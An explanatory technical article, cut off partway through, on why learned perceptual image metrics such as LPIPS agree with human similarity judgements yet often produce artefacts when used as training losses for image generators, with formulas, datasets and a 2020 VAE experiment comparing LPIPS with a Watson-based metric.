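# Why learned perceptual metrics match human similarity judgements but often fail as training losses for image generators

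## How image similarity is measured and how a generator learns from it

A perceptual metric takes two images and returns a number meant to grow with the difference people see between them. Engineers use these metrics to compare compression methods, check the output of restoration software and train neural networks that produce images. Older metrics are short formulas. Learned metrics are neural networks whose internal distances researchers have fitted to two-alternative judgements, in which a person sees a reference image and two distorted versions and picks the one closer to the reference.

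*A Loss Function for Generative Neural Networks Based on Watson's Perceptual Model* (Czolbe, Krause and colleagues, 2020) reports that generators trained on learned metrics alone produced strong artefacts, even though such metrics predict new human answers well. Generators trained on a much simpler model of early human vision produced cleaner images, although that model predicted the human answers less well. To see why this is puzzling, one needs to know what the metrics compute and how a generator learns from one.

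### Pixel differences and structural similarity

The simplest way to compare two images is to subtract them pixel by pixel, square the differences and take the average. For images $x$ and $y$ with $N$ pixels each, this mean squared error is

$$\text{MSE}(x,y)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i-y_i)^2 .$$

Mean squared error takes little computation, has no parameters to set and is easy to minimise, which Wang and Bovik (2009), in *Mean Squared Error*, give as reasons for its long popularity. It also treats each pixel independently of the others. Shuffling the pixels of both images in the same way leaves the score unchanged, even though the pictures become unrecognisable.

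Wang and Bovik altered a photograph of Einstein in several ways and computed the error for each version. Some of their results are below, along with scores on two other measures discussed later, for which a score of 1 means the images are identical.

| Change to the photograph | Mean squared error | SSIM | Wavelet SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness shift | 309 | 0.987 | 1.000 |
| Contrast stretch | 306 | 0.928 | 0.938 |
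| Blur | 308 | 0.641 | 0.603 |
| Heavy JPEG compression | 309 | 0.580 | 0.633 |
| Small shift to the right | 871 | 0.404 | 0.933 |

The first four versions have nearly the same squared error but look very different in quality. The shifted version looks almost perfect, even though its error is by far the largest.

Blur adds little total error because it replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours. Neighbouring pixels on a cheek or a plain wall are nearly equal, so averaging barely changes them. The large errors occur at edges and in fine texture, which cover few pixels but matter a great deal to viewers.

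An extreme example is an image of vertical stripes one pixel wide, alternating between black (stored as 0) and white (255). Shifting it one pixel sideways swaps black and white everywhere, so the mean squared error is 255², or 65,025. This is the largest error possible, yet a viewer would struggle to notice the change. Replacing the stripes with flat mid-grey changes every pixel by 127.5 and gives an error of about 16,256, a quarter as much, even though the stripes are gone.

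The same arithmetic explains why generators trained on squared error tend to blur. Suppose the generator's input doesn't determine which of the two positions the stripes occupy. Drawing either one gives an error of zero half the time and 65,025 the other half, about 32,500 on average. Grey gives 16,256 every time, so the generator learns to output grey.

The structural similarity index, or SSIM, was the best-known attempt to do better with a formula. Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, started from the idea that human vision is adapted to pick out structure, and that a change which leaves structure intact should cost little. Their index slides a window of 11 by 11 pixels over both images and compares three things inside it: average brightness, contrast (the standard deviation of the pixel values) and the pattern that remains once brightness and contrast have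 been evened out. In its usual form,

$$\text{SSIM}(x,y)=\frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y+C_1)(2\sigma_{xy}+C_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2)} ,$$

where $\mu_x$ and $\mu_y$ are the mean pixel values in the window, $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ the standard deviations, $\sigma_{xy}$ the covariance (how far the two patches rise and fall together), and $C_1$ and $C_2$ small constants that prevent division by zero. The score for the whole image is the average over all windows.

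A brightness shift changes only the first factor, so the Einstein photograph still scores 0.987. Blur reduces the contrast, which lowers the score. But SSIM still compares pixels at matching positions, so it has the same trouble with spatial shifts. Moving the striped image by one pixel makes the covariance negative, and SSIM falls close to −1, its worst value, while flat grey scores about 0. A later variant, shown in the last column of the table, compares wavelet coefficients (local wave-like components of the image) and tolerates small movements much better.

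### Distances between deep features

Learned metrics compare what a neural network computes from the two images instead of comparing their pixels directly. The network, or backbone, is usually one already trained to recognise objects in photographs, such as VGG, AlexNet or SqueezeNet. Each of its layers turns an image into a grid with a list of numbers at every position. Each number belongs to a channel that responds to some kind of pattern, from simple edges in the early layers to more complicated arrangements in the later ones.

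The standard metric of this type is LPIPS, short for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, which Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, introduced. To get the distance between a reference $x$ and a distorted version $x_0$, one runs both through the backbone and keeps the outputs of several layers. At every position in a layer, one divides the list of channel values by its length, so that it becomes a vector of length 1. This removes the overall strength of the response and keeps its pattern. One then subtracts the two vectors, multiplies each channel's difference by a weight, squares and adds up. Averaging over positions gives one number per layer, and the sum over layers is the distance:

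$$d(x,x_0)=\sum_{l}\frac{1}{H_l W_l}\sum_{i,j}\left\lVert w_l\odot\left(\hat{y}^{\,l}_{ij}-\hat{y}^{\,l}_{0,ij}\right)\right\rVert_2^2 .$$

Here $l$ indexes the layers, and the grid in layer $l$ has height $H_l$ and width $W_l$. The vectors $\hat{y}^{\,l}_{ij}$ and $\hat{y}^{\,l}_{0,ij}$ hold the normalised channel values of the reference and the distorted image at row $i$ and column $j$. The vector $w_l$ holds one weight per channel, $\odot$ means multiplication channel by channel, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_2^2$ means the sum of the squares. Czolbe and colleagues write the weights outside the square, which gives the same family of distances with $w^2$ in place of $w$.

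If every weight is 1, the formula depends only on the angle between the two feature vectors, since the squared distance between vectors of length 1 is 2 minus twice the cosine of that angle. This unweighted version already works without any human data. The weights, called calibration weights, adapt it to human judgements. The VGG version has 1,472 of them, one for each channel in the five layers used, and the backbone stays frozen.

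Fitting them needs a way to get from distances to choices, because people in these experiments never state a distance. They only say which of two distorted patches, $x_0$ or $x_1$, is closer to the reference. Zhang and colleagues compute both distances, $d_0$ and $d_1$, and feed the pair to a very small network $G$, which returns a probability that the person chose $x_1$. With $h$ equal to 1 if the person did choose $x_1$ and 0 otherwise, the quantity to minimise is the cross-entropy

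$$-h\log G(d_0,d_1)-(1-h)\log\bigl(1-G(d_0,d_1)\bigr) .$$

A prediction made with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss if it is right and about 2.3 if it is wrong. If two judges disagreed about a pair, $h$ is 0.5. Training adjusts the calibration weights and $G$ together over BAPPS, a large collection of such judgements on small patches. It resets any negative weight to zero, because a bigger difference in some feature should never bring two images closer together. With AlexNet, about half of the weights ended at zero. After fitting, $G$ is no longer needed, and people use only the distance.

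Czolbe and colleagues also tried a simpler $G$ that depends only on the difference between the two distances, divided by their sum, so distances of 0.2 and 0.3 give the same prediction as 2 and 3. This shows that two-alternative judgements train a metric to rank two distortions by severity without determining its overall scale. That is acceptable for evaluation, but someone has to choose the scale when the metric is used for training.

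### How a generator learns from a distance

The generator in the 2020 experiment was a variational autoencoder, or VAE. In an ordinary autoencoder, an encoder network compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called the code, and a decoder network tries to rebuild the image from it. Ordinary autoencoders are poor at making new images because nobody knows which codes decode to sensible pictures. In a VAE, the encoder instead produces a probability distribution over codes for each image, and the decoder receives a code drawn from it at random. Training also pushes all these distributions towards one fixed distribution, usually a standard bell curve in every dimension. After training, a new image can be made by drawing a code from the bell curve and decoding it. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (Kingma and Welling, 2019) describes the encoder and decoder as coupled models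 that support each other during learning.

The quantity that training minimises, the training loss, has two parts. In the version that Snell, Ridgeway and colleagues (2015), in *Learning to Generate Images With Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, wrote down for use with any differentiable image distance $d$, it is

$$C\cdot\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\bigl[d(x,\hat{x})\bigr]+D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\bigr) .$$

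The image is $x$, its code is $z$ and the decoder's reconstruction is $\hat{x}$. The encoder's cloud of codes is $q(z|x)$, the fixed bell curve is $p(z)$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over codes drawn from the cloud. The first part is the reconstruction term, where an image metric is used. The second part, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the cloud is from the bell curve.

In the original VAE theory, the reconstruction term is the log-probability of the true image given the decoder's output. If one assumes that the image equals the reconstruction plus Gaussian noise on each pixel, that log-probability is, up to a constant, minus the squared pixel distance divided by twice the variance of the noise. Using squared error in a VAE therefore treats the difference between an image and its reconstruction as this kind of noise, which is not a very good assumption. Czolbe and colleagues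 instead assume a probability proportional to $\exp(-L)$ for another distance $L$, so that $L$ replaces squared error in the reconstruction term. One can then usually no longer draw proper samples from the model's image distribution, and most papers show the decoder's direct output instead.

The constant $C$ sets the scale of the distance, which the human judgements don't determine. A large value favours faithful reconstructions, but it moves the clouds away from the bell curve and makes newly generated images worse. Snell and colleagues first divided each distance measure by its average over 10,000 random image pairs to make the measures comparable, then tried four values of $C$ and chose 1,000 for all of them. They compared squared error, absolute error and a multi-scale version of SSIM as training losses. People ranked the reconstruction from the SSIM-trained VAE first for 992 of 1,000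 images, so in this case the metric closer to human perception was also the better loss.

### Scoring images and steering them

A metric used as an evaluator receives images that others have made and puts them in order. It does its job if the order is right for the images that turn up. A training loss has a different effect. At each step, training computes the gradient of the distance, which lists for every pixel of $\hat{x}$ how the distance would change if that pixel became slightly brighter or darker. The chain rule carries this back into the decoder's weights $\theta$:

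$$\frac{\partial d}{\partial \theta}=\frac{\partial d}{\partial \hat{x}}\cdot\frac{\partial \hat{x}}{\partial \theta} .$$

With squared error, the gradient pulls each pixel straight towards its target value. With LPIPS, the gradient passes back through the whole backbone and points towards whatever pixel changes would bring the features closer. Over many thousands of steps, the metric determines which images the generator produces, including kinds of image that no human judge saw during fitting. The cross-entropy above tests how the metric orders the pairs in the dataset, but it does not directly constrain the metric's gradient around a half-trained generator's output.

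People often go from using a metric to measure similarity to using it as a training loss without comment. *CMT* (2025), which presents a training method for fast image generators, justifies using LPIPS as a loss on the grounds that it matches human vision more closely. *Synesthesia of Machines (SoM)-Empowered Wireless Image Transmission over Complex Dynamic Channel* (2025) uses LPIPS, together with squared error, both to train a system that sends images by radio and to score the results. Such scores need careful interpretation, because a network tends to do well on whatever measure it was trained to optimise. Snell and colleagues found that their network trained on SSIM scored better on SSIM than its counterpart trained on squared error for 97% of held-out images, but worse on squared error for about 70%.

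Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the two uses directly in *The Unanticipated Asymmetry Between Perceptual Optimization and Assessment*. They built six metrics with the same formula and different backbones, measured how well each predicted human quality ratings, and then trained the same image-enlarging network with each one. The metrics that predicted ratings better did not reliably train the network better. A VGG backbone with random weights was the worst predictor on every rating benchmark, but when it was used alone as the loss, the network's images had an average quality score of 58.0, compared with 54.4 for a trained ResNet-50 and 42.0 for CLIP-ViT, a larger and more recent type of network. Trained VGG did best, at 59.4. The study tested only six metrics, and its quality scores came from four automatic models, which are less convincing than human viewers. Still, the result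 is evidence against the idea that a metric that predicts human ratings well will also work well as a training loss.

### Capacity, inductive bias and regularisation

Explanations for this mismatch use three terms from machine learning. The first is capacity, the range of functions a model can fit, which people often approximate by counting adjustable parameters. For LPIPS, the count is 1,472 if it includes only the weights fitted to human judgements, but many millions if it also includes the frozen VGG layers that the gradient passes through.

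Inductive bias is the set of assumptions that a model's structure or earlier training supplies where the data don't determine the answer. SSIM has a strong bias built into its formula, while the bias of LPIPS comes largely from a backbone trained to tell objects apart. Kingma and Welling describe the general tension in asking for models that are flexible enough to adapt to the data but also build in prior knowledge.

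Regularisation is anything added to a metric or a loss that restricts or smooths the solutions it allows. The rule against negative calibration weights is a mild example. So is the second part of the VAE objective, which *Variational Lossy Autoencoder* (2016) treats as a regulariser on an ordinary autoencoder, but it acts on the codes and doesn't change the image distance. A common way to restrict the images themselves is to add a pixel term, the squared or absolute difference between pixel values, to the perceptual loss.

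## How closely learned metrics match human choices

Most of the evidence that learned metrics agree with people comes from one dataset, Berkeley-Adobe Perceptual Patch Similarity (BAPPS). Zhang and colleagues built it to fit LPIPS and to compare LPIPS with other metrics. Researchers still use the dataset; *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026), for example, uses it to test whether neural network features preserve low-level similarity as people see it.

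### What the judges saw

BAPPS holds about 484,000 two-alternative judgements on patches of 64 by 64 pixels. They cover almost 188,000 triplets, each made up of a reference and two distorted versions. Earlier datasets gathered many judgements on few images. The largest, TID2013, had 500,000 judgements on 3,000 distorted versions of only 25 images. Zhang and colleagues chose small patches partly because the space of full photographs is far too large to cover with judgements. Even a patch of this size contains 12,288 numbers, one for each of three colours at every pixel. Small patches also draw people's attention to colour, texture and sharpness, because they contain little else to judge.

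Twenty of the distortions come from ordinary image editing, such as changes of brightness or colour, noise, blur, small shifts and warps, and JPEG compression. Another 308 apply two of these in sequence. The remaining 96 come from autoencoders, a type of neural network, that Zhang and colleagues trained on jobs such as removing noise, restoring colour or enlarging an image. They gave each autoencoder a different architecture and mix of losses, and stopped training after a single pass through 1.3 million photographs. They wanted to collect the artefacts that such networks typically leave, rather than do these jobs well.

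The training set has 151,400 triplets with two judges each. The test triplets have five judges each and use patches from a different collection of photographs. Four further test sets contain the output of real software for super-resolution (enlarging an image), frame interpolation (generating new frames between existing video frames), video deblurring and colourisation. Zhang and colleagues used none of these 26,900 additional triplets for fitting.

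The judges worked online and took about three seconds per answer. About 90% of them got at least 14 of 15 control questions right, so most were paying attention. A more serious concern is that "closer" has no fixed meaning, so one judge may go by colour and another by sharpness. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment using a question with a correct answer. They showed people a reference patch for one second, then another patch after a quarter of a second, and asked whether the two were the same. Metrics that did well on the two-alternative test were also good at predicting which pairs people would confuse, with a correlation of 0.93 across metrics, so the two-alternative choices seem to reflect how visible a distortion is.

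### The agreement score and the human ceiling

For one triplet, the agreement score is the share of judges who made the same choice as the metric. The score for a dataset is the average over its triplets. *Learning a distance measure from the information-estimation geometry of data* (2025) gives the formula with ties included. If $p$ is the share of judges who found $x_0$ closer to the reference, and $d_0$ and $d_1$ are the metric's two distances, the score for a triplet is

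$$p\cdot\mathbf{1}[d_0<d_1]+(1-p)\cdot\mathbf{1}[d_0>d_1]+\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\mathbf{1}[d_0=d_1] ,$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Guessing at random gives 50% on average.

If four of five judges chose $x_0$, a metric that also picks $x_0$ scores 0.80 and one that picks $x_1$ scores 0.20. A person who chooses $x_0$ 80% of the time, matching the judges, scores 0.80 on those answers and 0.20 on the rest, for an average of $0.8^2+0.2^2=0.68$. If a fraction $p$ of judges choose $x_0$, the average for a person who matches them is $p^2+(1-p)^2$.

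Averaged over all six test sets, this human score is 73.9%. A metric can score higher, although Zhang and colleagues call this a human ceiling. When the judges split 5 to 0, 4 to 1 or 3 to 2, a metric that always matched the majority would score 100%, 80% or 60%, while the human score is 100%, 68% or 52%. A human average of 73.9% therefore means that such a metric would score between 78% and 84%. No real metric could be expected to score that high, because many of the 3-to-2 splits would have gone the other way with five different judges.

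The human score also slightly overstates how often people agree. It is the chance that two randomly drawn judges agree, but one draw in five picks the same judge twice. With a 4-to-1 split, only six of the ten possible pairs of different judges agree, so the score should be 0.60 rather than 0.68. Removing these self-comparisons, by subtracting 0.2 and dividing by 0.8, lowers the overall human score from 73.9% to about 67.4%. A metric isn't one of the judges, so its score needs no correction. A metric at 70% therefore agrees with a randomly chosen judge a little more often than a second judge would.

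### Scores of simple, uncalibrated and calibrated metrics

The table gives agreement scores as percentages. The first column averages the tests on hand-made and network-made distortions, the same kinds that Zhang and colleagues used to fit the calibration weights. The second averages the four tests on real algorithms.

| Metric | Familiar distortions | Real algorithms | All six test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
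| Squared distance | 68.9 | 60.3 | 63.2 |
| SSIM | 69.7 | 59.8 | 63.1 |
| Network with random weights | 70.6 | 61.1 | 64.3 |
| SqueezeNet, uncalibrated | 78.0 | 64.0 | 68.6 |
| AlexNet, uncalibrated | 76.8 | 65.0 | 68.9 |
| VGG, uncalibrated | 75.7 | 62.6 | 67.0 |
| SqueezeNet, calibrated | 79.8 | 65.1 | 70.0 |
| AlexNet, calibrated | 78.7 | 65.3 | 69.8 |
| VGG, calibrated | 79.4 | 64.1 | 69.2 |
| Human score | 82.6 | 69.5 | 73.9 |

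SSIM does no better than squared distance here, probably because BAPPS contains many shifts and warps, which SSIM was not designed to handle. The network with random weights scores only about one point higher than squared distance, so its layered structure explains little of the success of deep features. Training explains much more, and it doesn't have to involve naming objects. A network trained to solve jigsaw puzzles made from photographs scored 68.1% overall without calibration, about the same as the recognition networks.

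Most of the gain over the simple formulas comes from the backbone. Calibration added 1.8 to 3.7 points on the familiar distortions but only 0.3 to 1.5 on real algorithms. The gain on real algorithms was small but consistent, with 11 of the 12 individual scores improving. Retraining the whole backbone on the judgements further raised the scores on familiar distortions but slightly lowered the average on real algorithms for all three networks.

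The lead of learned metrics over squared distance also depends heavily on the type of distortion. On hand-made distortions, calibrated SqueezeNet scored 76.1% and squared distance 59.9%, a gap of 16 points. The gap was under 6 points on network-made distortions (83.5% against 77.8%) and about 5 points on distortions from real algorithms. The lead is smallest on the kinds of artefact one would expect from an image generator.

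On colourisation, only some of the networks keep their advantage over squared distance. Squared distance scored 63.5%, ahead of VGG both without calibration (60.2%) and with it (62.5%). AlexNet and SqueezeNet stayed ahead of squared distance, both at 65.3% after calibration, but image generation had mostly used VGG for its losses.

With self-comparisons removed, the human scores fall to about 78% for the familiar distortions and 62% for the real algorithms. All three calibrated metrics score higher than humans in both categories. By this measure, learned metrics predict a person's choice at least as well as another person's answer does, although this is a modest achievement on real algorithms because people agree so little about them.

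### Three meanings of "held out"

A good score is evidence that a perceptual metric matches human choices only if the test data were held out from fitting. For these metrics, "held out" can mean three things.

The easiest test uses new photographs with known distortions. Calibrated metrics score 79% to 80% on it, close to the human score of 82.6%. A harder test uses the output of algorithms that were not used in the fitting. The metrics' scores drop to between 64% and 65%, but the human score also drops, to 69.5%, because the differences between real algorithms are often subtle. Calibration still improves the metrics' scores slightly on this test, so its benefit generalizes to some extent.

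A metric meant for use as a training loss should be tested on images produced by minimising it. BAPPS doesn't include such images, because Zhang and colleagues fixed all the images before any metric ranked them. Suppose a metric gives a very small distance to some ugly kind of image that appears in one test triplet out of a thousand. The mistake can lower the agreement score by at most 0.1 percentage points, but a generator that minimises the metric may learn to produce such images all the time, because they lower its loss.

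Some BAPPS patches are a partial exception, because they come from networks that trained partly on deep features. The 96 distorting networks trained only briefly, on losses that combined pixel differences, distances between VGG features and an adversarial term in varying proportions. None of them could have minimised LPIPS, because its calibration weights didn't exist until the human judgements had been collected. Researchers later had to generate images by minimising a metric, and collect new rankings, to find out how people see such images.

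### Agreement in 2025 and 2026

Agreement on BAPPS has hardly changed since 2018. *Multidimensional Observer Model and Perceptual Dimensions of Human Image Quality Assessment* (2026) reports 68.8% for its own model of a human observer, the highest of the metrics it compares. All metrics do worse on BAPPS than on PieAPP, a dataset with up to 40 answers per comparison, and the paper gives the small number of judges in BAPPS as one reason. *A new Image Similarity Metric for a Perceptual and Transparent Geometric* (2026) describes a hand-designed metric that agrees with people better than other low-level formulas and nearly as well as deep metrics. BAPPS may have little room left to separate good metrics from each other.

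Progress has been much clearer on larger differences between images. *DreamSim* (Fu, Tamir and colleagues, 2023) used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make 100,000 triplets of whole images, each triplet from a single short prompt. The images differ in pose, layout, colour or the number of objects. People judged the triplets in up to ten rounds, and triplets that drew conflicting answers were dropped. The remaining 20,019 triplets, with an average of seven votes each, make up the NIGHTS dataset.

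The metric DreamSim joins the features of three large pretrained networks (DINO, CLIP and OpenCLIP) and measures the angle between the resulting vectors. Without any fitting, this combination agreed with people on 90.8% of the NIGHTS test triplets. After Fu and colleagues adjusted about 0.67% of the networks' parameters, agreement rose to 96.2%.

These percentages aren't comparable with those on BAPPS. NIGHTS keeps only triplets with unanimous human judgements, so its human score is 100% by construction, and it lacks the difficult cases that lower every score on BAPPS. *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (Wang, Nitzan and colleagues, 2026) tests the same metrics on both datasets. These include Qwen3-VL-Embedding, a general-purpose network for images and text, and a new metric made by fitting that network to a million new judgements about particular aspects of images, such as lighting or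 pose.

| Metric | BAPPS | NIGHTS |
|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 68.4 | 76.4 |
| DreamSim | 68.3 | 96.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding | 65.2 | 87.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding, fitted to aspect judgements | 67.3 | 94.0 |

LPIPS and DreamSim score equally well on BAPPS, with a standard error of 0.2 points, but LPIPS scores 20 points lower than DreamSim on NIGHTS. LPIPS compares features position by position, which works poorly when an object turns or the layout changes, and the patches used to fit it included no such changes. It therefore matches human judgements well mainly for changes that leave the content of the image in place.

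Another test in the same paper supports the same conclusion. Wang and colleagues collected two-alternative judgements on the output of 17 recent algorithms, asking about one aspect at a time and discarding ties. Humans scored about 89% on this set. LPIPS scored 96.9%, as high as any model tested, on new views of a 3D scene, where every algorithm rendered the scene from the same camera position and the images line up. It scored only 65.9% on 3D objects reconstructed from a single photograph, where the camera angle varied, and 62.2% on edited images. The comparison is somewhat unfair to LPIPS, which returns the same distance whichever aspect the question is about, but this was equally true for the new views, where it did well.

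### Where LPIPS and people rank recent methods differently

BAPPS doesn't cover comparisons between a picture and people's attempts to recreate it with a text-to-image generator. In *CLPIPS*, Trinh, Rothenberger and colleagues (2026) asked 20 participants to recreate ten target images each, revising their prompt ten times per image, and then to rank their ten attempts by similarity to the target. The rank correlation between LPIPS and the participants was 0.43, where 1 would mean identical orders and 0 no relation. Refitting only the weights that combine the features, with the AlexNet backbone frozen, raised it to 0.52, so the features held some information that the original weights had underused. Trinh and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't directly tested whether the new weights generalize to unseen images.

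Fusconi, Costanzino and colleagues reported a sharper disagreement in *Benchmarking Learnable Representations for Gigapixel Image Compression and Super-Resolution* (October 2026). They shrank ten images of about a billion pixels each by a factor of four or eight, then enlarged them again with different methods. One was bicubic interpolation, a decades-old formula that fills in new pixels from their neighbours. The others fitted a small model to each shrunken image and used it to produce a full-resolution version. The best of these, MetricGrids, combines a grid of learned values with a small neural network. For nine of the ten images, 170 people ranked crops from four methods by quality.

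At fourfold enlargement, people put bicubic interpolation first in 767 of 1,530 rankings and MetricGrids first in 593. LPIPS ranked MetricGrids higher, with an average distance of 0.287 on the nine images against 0.341 for bicubic interpolation. On a panorama of Venice, 145 of the 170 participants preferred the bicubic version and 22 preferred MetricGrids, but MetricGrids had the smaller LPIPS distance, 0.363 against 0.431. The disagreement was reversed on a microscope image of kidney tissue, where 86 people put MetricGrids first and only 46 the bicubic version, but bicubic interpolation had a much smaller LPIPS distance (0.070 against 0.275). Of these two methods, the one with the smaller LPIPS distance also received more first-choice votes on only two of the nine images.

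At eightfold enlargement, people rated the two methods about equally, but LPIPS again gave MetricGrids the better average score. On seven of the ten images, it also gave a smaller distance to nearest-neighbour enlargement, which repeats pixels in square blocks, than to bicubic interpolation. Fusconi and colleagues connect this with LPIPS's known tendency to penalise blur more than jagged or blocky edges.

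Nine images are a small sample, and some of the disagreement may arise because participants ranked the quality of selected crops, whereas LPIPS measured the whole image's distance from the original. Still, BAPPS also covers image enlargement, and LPIPS did relatively well on it there. Training on the metric can't explain the mismatch, because none of the ranked methods used LPIPS as its loss.

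## The 2020 experiment with variational autoencoders

A metric's agreement score doesn't show what a generator will produce when it minimises that metric. Czolbe and colleagues tested this directly by fitting two versions of LPIPS and a far smaller metric, Watson-DFT, to the same BAPPS judgements, and then training VAEs with each as the only reconstruction loss. Watson-DFT builds on a 1990s model of early human vision, and its parts are simple enough to explain one at a time.

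### Watson's model of visible errors

Andrew Watson, a vision scientist at NASA, wanted to know how coarsely a JPEG file can store each component of an image before people notice. His method, described in *DCT quantization matrices visually optimized for individual images* (Watson, 1993), starts like JPEG by cutting a greyscale image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. The discrete cosine transform, or DCT, then rewrites each block as a sum of 64 fixed wave patterns, from a uniform patch to a fine checkerboard. The coefficient $c_{ijk}$ gives the strength of pattern $(i,j)$ in block $k$.

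People see some of these patterns more easily than others. Earlier experiments had measured the smallest coefficient that viewers could detect for each pattern. These thresholds, $t_{ij}$, form the model's sensitivity table. An error of a given size matters more in a pattern with a low threshold.

The table assumes a plain background of average brightness, so Watson corrects it for the actual image. One correction, luminance masking, reflects the fact that errors are harder to see on a bright background:

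$$t_{ijk}=t_{ij}\left(\frac{c_{00k}}{\bar{c}_{00}}\right)^{0.649} .$$

Here $c_{00k}$ represents the average brightness of block $k$, and $\bar{c}_{00}$ is the corresponding value for a display at average brightness. Every threshold rises by about 57% in a block twice as bright as average.

The other correction, contrast masking, reflects the fact that a pattern is harder to see on top of a similar pattern:

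$$m_{ijk}=\max\left(t_{ijk},\;|c_{ijk}|^{0.7}\,t_{ijk}^{0.3}\right) .$$

Suppose the threshold for some pattern is 2 and the original block contains that pattern with a coefficient of 40. The masked threshold is then about 16, so an error of 8 is half the threshold. On a plain wall, where the threshold stays at 2, the same error would be four times the threshold. Watson leaves the average-brightness coefficient out of this step because luminance masking already accounts for it.

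Dividing each error by its masked threshold expresses it in just-noticeable differences. The last step pools these into one number. In the form that Czolbe and colleagues use, with $c'_{ijk}$ for the coefficients of the distorted image, the distance is

$$D(c,c')=\left(\sum_{i,j,k}\left|\frac{c_{ijk}-c'_{ijk}}{m_{ijk}}\right|^{p}\right)^{1/p} .$$

According to Watson's *Visually optimal DCT quantization matrices for individual images*, experiments on how faint patterns combine suggest an exponent $p$ between 3 and 4. With an exponent of 4, sixteen errors of one just-noticeable difference count as much as one error of two such differences. Under squared error, four would be enough, so an exponent of 4 gives large local errors more weight.

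The thresholds depend only on the original image, so swapping the two images can change the distance. In a training loss, this dependence prevents a decoder from masking its errors by adding texture to raise the thresholds.

Watson's thresholds also apply to images viewed at 32 pixels per degree of visual angle. For an image 256 pixels high, that means sitting about seven picture heights away. Someone who zooms in on a generated face will see errors that fall below these thresholds.

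### Turning the model into a training loss

A compression program only needs the value of Watson's distance, but a generator needs its gradient. The maximum in the contrast-masking step has a kink where its two arguments are equal, so Czolbe and colleagues replaced it with a smooth version:

$$\operatorname{smax}(a,b)=\frac{a\,e^{a}+b\,e^{b}}{e^{a}+e^{b}} .$$

The smooth maximum of 1 and 2 is 1.73 instead of 2, and for 2 and 16 it is practically 16. The loss also adds a tiny constant under the root to keep the computation stable when two images are almost identical.

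A bigger change concerns small movements. Shifting an image by a pixel can alter its DCT coefficients a great deal. Czolbe and colleagues therefore switched to the discrete Fourier transform (the "DFT" in the metric's name), which describes each wave by an amplitude $A$, its strength, and a phase $\Phi$, the position of its crests. A small shift changes the phases but leaves the amplitudes nearly the same, apart from whatever enters or leaves the block at its edges. The new distance applies Watson's formula to the amplitudes and adds a separate penalty for the phases:

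$$D_{\text{DFT}}=D(A,A')+\sum_{i,j,k}w_{ij}\arccos\bigl(\cos(\Phi_{ijk}-\Phi'_{ijk})\bigr) .$$

The arccosine of the cosine turns any phase difference into an angle between 0 and $\pi$, and $w_{ij}$ is a weight for each frequency. In the example of stripes one pixel wide, a shift of one pixel leaves every amplitude unchanged and incurs only the phase penalty. Replacing the stripes with flat grey removes their amplitude altogether. If the phase weight is small enough, the shifted stripes come out closer to the original than the grey does, whereas squared error and SSIM get this order wrong.

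To handle colour, Czolbe and colleagues split the image into a brightness channel and two colour channels, computed a distance in each and learned a weight for each distance. With a fixed grid of blocks, a decoder can learn to produce images that look right inside each block but have visible seams between blocks. To prevent this, they shifted the grid by a random number of pixels during training, so that no position stayed on a boundary.

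When they tested Watson's published values against human judgements, the distance underestimated differences in fine, high-frequency detail. This suits compression, where dropping fine noise saves space, but a generator trained with this distance could produce too much noise. They therefore kept the form of Watson's model but fitted the sensitivity table, the exponents and the other weights to BAPPS, the same human judgements used to calibrate LPIPS. Watson-DFT has fewer than 150 such parameters, while each LPIPS version has more than 1,000 calibration weights.

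### Agreement scores against generated images

The two LPIPS versions used the VGG and SqueezeNet backbones. Czolbe and colleagues trained VAEs on MNIST, which contains small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and celebA, which contains photographs of celebrities' faces, here reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. Each metric served as the reconstruction term on its own, without a pixel term. The baselines were SSIM and Jonathan Barron's Adaptive-Loss.

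| Metric | Agreement with human judges | Digits | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS-Squeeze | Highest | Unrecognisable | Strong warping |
| LPIPS-VGG | Slightly lower | Poor | Fine detail, grid-like artefacts |
| Watson-DFT | Clearly lower than both LPIPS versions | Clear | Clean but too smooth |

Among these three metrics, the better a metric agreed with people, the worse its images were. The baselines, SSIM and Adaptive-Loss, don't fit that pattern, because they agreed with people less often than Watson-DFT did and their images were also worse. The experiment therefore suggests that agreement failed as a guide to choosing a loss when the comparison included metrics built on deep recognition networks, not that it is useless in general.

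The failure was also much more complete on digits than on faces. *Compression for better image generation* (Czolbe, 2020), a short summary for a general audience by the paper's first author, says that models trained with either LPIPS version fail to generate digits. It describes the faces from both LPIPS-VGG and Watson-DFT as better than the blurry ones from SSIM. Which of the two gave better faces depends partly on whether the viewer minds artefacts more than missing detail.

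Czolbe and colleagues also measured the cost of each loss. These are their figures for colour images.

| Loss | Time (seconds) | Memory (megabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| Watson-DFT | 16.2 | 114 |
| LPIPS-Squeeze | 14.1 | 546 |
| LPIPS-VGG | 56.8 | 2,214 |

Watson-DFT was about 3.5 times faster than LPIPS-VGG in the paper's measurements, although the paper's text gives the figure as six. LPIPS-Squeeze was slightly faster than Watson-DFT. Watson-DFT needs about a nineteenth of the memory of LPIPS-VGG, which leaves more room on the graphics card for the generator.

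### The proposed explanation

Czolbe and colleagues attribute the poor images to weak generalization. They argue that LPIPS learned to judge the kinds of images and distortions in BAPPS, but the VAEs produced other kinds. Their explanation combines four claims, some of which could be true without the others.

- LPIPS is flexible, which helps it fit the judgements but makes it less reliable on unfamiliar images. In support, they point out that LPIPS-Squeeze, which they regard as more flexible than LPIPS-VGG, fitted the judgements better and gave worse images.
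- Networks trained to recognise objects learn to ignore noise, blur and small distortions, since a blurred dog is still a dog. Calibration doesn't fully undo this, so a decoder can produce visible artefacts at little cost.
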